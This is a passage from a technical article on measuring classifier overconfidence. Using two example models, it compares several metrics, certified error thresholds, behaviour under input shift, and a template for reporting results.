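CSR is at least e / (1 − m0). If m0 is above the accuracy, 1 − m0 is below e, so CSR must be above 1. The bound is loose when the errors have mixed confidences. For A it is 0.10 / 0.162 = 0.62, far below the actual CSR of 2.4, because the 200 errors at 0.99 contribute most of the sum in CSR, while m0 averages them with 800 others.

Chance alone can move CSR away from 1. For a calibrated classifier, the standard deviation of CSR is the square root of the average of c / (1 − c) over all inputs, divided by √N. That is 0.09 for A, so A's CSR of 2.4 is about 16 standard deviations above 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert this distance into what they call a risk probability. The name can mislead, because it measures the strength of the evidence for overconfidence, not how much harm the errors would do.

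On the 15 data sets that they classified with XGBoost, the results for CSR were:

| Confidence | Average CSR | CSR over 1 by at least three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.12 | 2 of 15 data sets |
| After isotonic regression | 326,167 | 10 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.90 | 0 of 15 |

Isotonic regression can produce confidences of exactly 1. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores. The average is so large because several data sets have a CSR above 100,000. A team that recalibrated with isotonic regression and checked only ECE could easily miss CSRs this high.

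CSR's main weakness is that a single error can dominate it. If one of A's 200 confident errors had a confidence of 0.999999 instead of 0.99, A's m0 would hardly change, but its CSR would rise from 2.4 to about 102. That one "error" could be a labelling mistake. An error with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the ratio infinite, and ordinary computer arithmetic often rounds confidences to 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers did this to 82% of one accurate network's confidences on photographs from ten classes. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the network's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 by separating answers that had been tied. Evaluators can cap confidences just below 1, but they should then publish the cap, since it can determine the size of the ratio.

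CSR also falls when a network becomes less confident about everything. At T = 2, A makes the same 1,000 errors and has a CSR of 0.46, almost the same as B's. A CSR of at most 1 is useful evidence that the raw numbers don't overstate the network's reliability, but it doesn't show which of two networks is better at flagging its mistakes.

### Scores that reward and penalise confidence

Other measures are meant to summarise the whole trade-off in one number. In *Trust, or Don't Predict*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025) object that two networks can have the same AURC and behave very differently at the threshold in use. Their alternative, confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA), uses only answers whose confidence c is above a threshold τ. Each answer gets a weight of (c − τ) / (1 − τ), positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong, and CWSA is the average of these signed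 weights.

This penalises confident errors, but it rewards confident right answers just as strongly, and most networks have many more of those. At τ = 0.5, A scores 0.77 and B 0.53. If A gave every answer a confidence of 1, including its 1,000 errors, its score would rise to 0.80. Shahnazari and colleagues present CWSA as a measure that exposes overconfidence, but in their own results at the same threshold, a simulated overconfident classifier scored higher than a simulated calibrated one (0.797 against 0.731), with almost equal accuracy (94.3% and 93.8%).

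The harmonic mean of rewards (HMR) is biased in the opposite direction. Sakai (2024), in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, proposes it for systems that answer users' questions. It combines the two averages used throughout these comparisons:

HMR = 2 × (1 − m0) × m1 / (1 − m0 + m1).

HMR always gets worse when a wrong answer becomes more confident or a right one less confident, but ECE can improve. In one of Sakai's examples, raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.6 improves ECE from 0.178 to 0.156, because the classifier was underconfident in that bin. HMR worsens, as it should, falling from 0.557 to 0.489.

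But HMR is 0.28 for A and 0.41 for B. Raising A's temperature to 2 lifts its score to 0.43, ahead of B, without changing its answers. So neither CWSA nor HMR is enough to compare networks with different average confidence.

### Certifying an error limit

A threshold that works on a test set may have worked partly by luck. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, shows how to choose one with a statistical guarantee, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 92.9% accuracy:

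1. Fix a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them on a separate labelled calibration set.
3. Work out an upper bound on the true error rate from these counts.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, choose the one that accepts the most answers.

Trying many thresholds gives luck many chances, so the bounds have to be stricter. Gogulapati tried five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, 315 combinations in all, and set the bounds so that all of them would hold together with 95% confidence. With a limit of 5%, the share of test images accepted was as follows:

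| Confidence score | AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Softmax scores combined with feature distance | 0.881 | not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Feature distance alone | 0.822 | not certified | not certified | 62.0% |

Feature distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of its predicted class. Adding it to softmax confidence made the ranking worse, especially near the top. There were 34 errors among the 5,000 answers ranked highest by the combined score, compared with 8 for softmax confidence alone. Certifying anything with a weaker score also requires more labelled data.

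Gogulapati separates three numbers that reports often confuse. For softmax confidence with 1,000 calibration images, the limit was 5%, the upper bound was 4.04%, and the error rate on the test set was 2.06%. Only the upper bound supports the guarantee. When no threshold qualifies, he writes "not certified" and leaves the error rate undefined. The error rate among B's accepted answers at 0.90 should also be reported as undefined.

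Suppose 1,000 calibration inputs had the same proportions as the test set for A and B, and the operator had chosen a threshold for each in advance to accept 80% of answers. A would have 20 errors among 800 accepted answers, and the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 3.6%. B would have 40 errors and a bound of about 6.5%. A would meet a 5% limit and B would not. Changing the temperature would not alter this, because the thresholds would move with the confidences.

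The photographs were all clean, despite the name ShiftGuard, and Gogulapati trained the network only once. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the calibration images.

### When the inputs change

The inputs a classifier receives in use often differ from its test data. For one network on ten-class photographs, Jaeger and colleagues found that AURC rose from 0.006 on clean images to 0.093 on images with blur, noise and similar damage. CSR doesn't solve this problem either. Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that a good result on one kind of data can mislead once the inputs shift.

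An evaluator should therefore measure average confidence, m0 and accuracy on the same set of shifted inputs. Suppose that A and B each classify 10,000 images taken in fog, and each model now gives half of its answers at its higher confidence level. A gets 4,500 of those 5,000 answers right, and 2,500 of the other 5,000. B gets 4,400 right at its higher level and 2,600 at its lower level.

| | A, clean | A, fog | B, clean | B, fog |
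|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy a | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence μ | 0.952 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.750 |
| Misplaced confidence m0 | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.730 | 0.690 |
| CSR | 2.4 | 6.3 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Errors with c ≥ 0.82 | 200 | 500 | 400 | 600 |

In fog, A makes three times as many errors, and 10% of its answers at 0.99 confidence are wrong, up from 2.5% on clean images. But its m0 falls slightly, because most of the new errors are at 0.80. Subtracting the m0 for fog from the average confidence on clean images is even more misleading, because it gives 0.120, which looks better than the 0.114 for clean images alone. The correct difference, with both numbers measured in fog, is 0.063.

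The results in fog are also the best argument for B. Its answers at 0.85 confidence are still right 88% of the time, so a person can rely on that number, while A's 0.99 is now far above its actual accuracy. With a threshold of 0.82, however, A still lets through fewer errors than B for the same number of accepted answers.

Evaluators should fix the temperature and the threshold before the test, using data other than the shifted test set. A temperature of 1.58 matched A's average confidence to its accuracy on clean inputs, but in fog it leaves an average confidence of 0.83 against an accuracy of 0.70. Fitting the temperature to the labelled fog images would lower the average confidence to 0.70, and the report would no longer show the overconfidence. The system would still be overconfident in use, because the images it will meet there can't be labelled in advance.

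A report should also name the kinds of shift it tested, because a score that works well on one may work poorly on another. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, a score based on distance between features was among the best at rejecting images from unrelated new classes. On ordinary wildlife photographs, the same score did worse than softmax confidence from the same network, with an AURC of 0.188 against 0.086.

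### A reporting template

A report on A and B could look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs, classes, errors | 10,000, 2, 1,000 | 10,000, 2, 1,000 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average confidence μ | 0.952 | 0.810 |
| m0, with 95% interval | 0.838 (0.833–0.843) | 0.730 (0.724–0.736) |
| Confidence when right m1 | 0.965 | 0.819 |
| m0 after matching μ to accuracy | 0.755 | 0.815 |
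| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.722 |
| Threshold 0.90: RER and RAR | 2.0% and 78% | 0% and 0% |
| Coverage 80%: RER and RAR | 2.0% and 78% | 4.0% and 76% |
| Coverage with at most 3% of accepted answers wrong | 80% | 0% |
| AURC | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| CSR | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| Fog: accuracy, μ, m0 | 0.70, 0.895, 0.832 | 0.70, 0.750, 0.690 |
| Fog, threshold 0.82: RER and RAR | 5.0% and 45% | 6.0% and 44% |

The lines on thresholds and coverage should matter most in the decision, because they count mistakes that nobody would review. The other lines explain these results. A CSR of 2.4 means the operator should not read A's 0.99 as a 1% chance of error, and the matched m0 shows that B's lower raw figure comes from its lower average confidence. If some mistakes are more harmful than others, the report should also give RER and m0 for each harmful kind of error. In a real report, the 80% and 3% lines need their own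 intervals and thresholds chosen on separate data.

On these figures, A is the better choice wherever the operator can set the threshold. With a fixed threshold, B would let through fewer errors only if the threshold were above 0.65 and no higher than 0.80, or above 0.85, where B would accept nothing.

### Signs that a claim rests on lower confidence alone

Readers of a published comparison rarely get such a table. Several signs suggest that a network with a low m0 is simply less confident about everything:

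- The paper gives confidence on wrong answers but leaves out confidence on right answers and the overall average.
- Confidence on right answers has fallen by about as much as confidence on wrong ones.
- The network's accuracy is well above its average confidence, as B's is on clean inputs.
- The claim counts errors above a cutoff, such as 0.8, that few of the network's right answers reach either.
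- Fewer errors pass a fixed threshold, but the paper doesn't say how many right answers still pass it.
- The training recipe includes label smoothing, mixup or bounded outputs, or the two networks had different temperatures.
- AUROC and the error rate at equal coverage are missing, or are no better than the rival's.

The last sign is the most informative when the paper reports the figures for it. A paper can show the first six signs even if its network has become better at flagging its mistakes, because a method may both lower average confidence and improve the ranking. If the two networks are equally accurate and make the same number of errors at every coverage, the lower m0 does not help an operator who can move the threshold.
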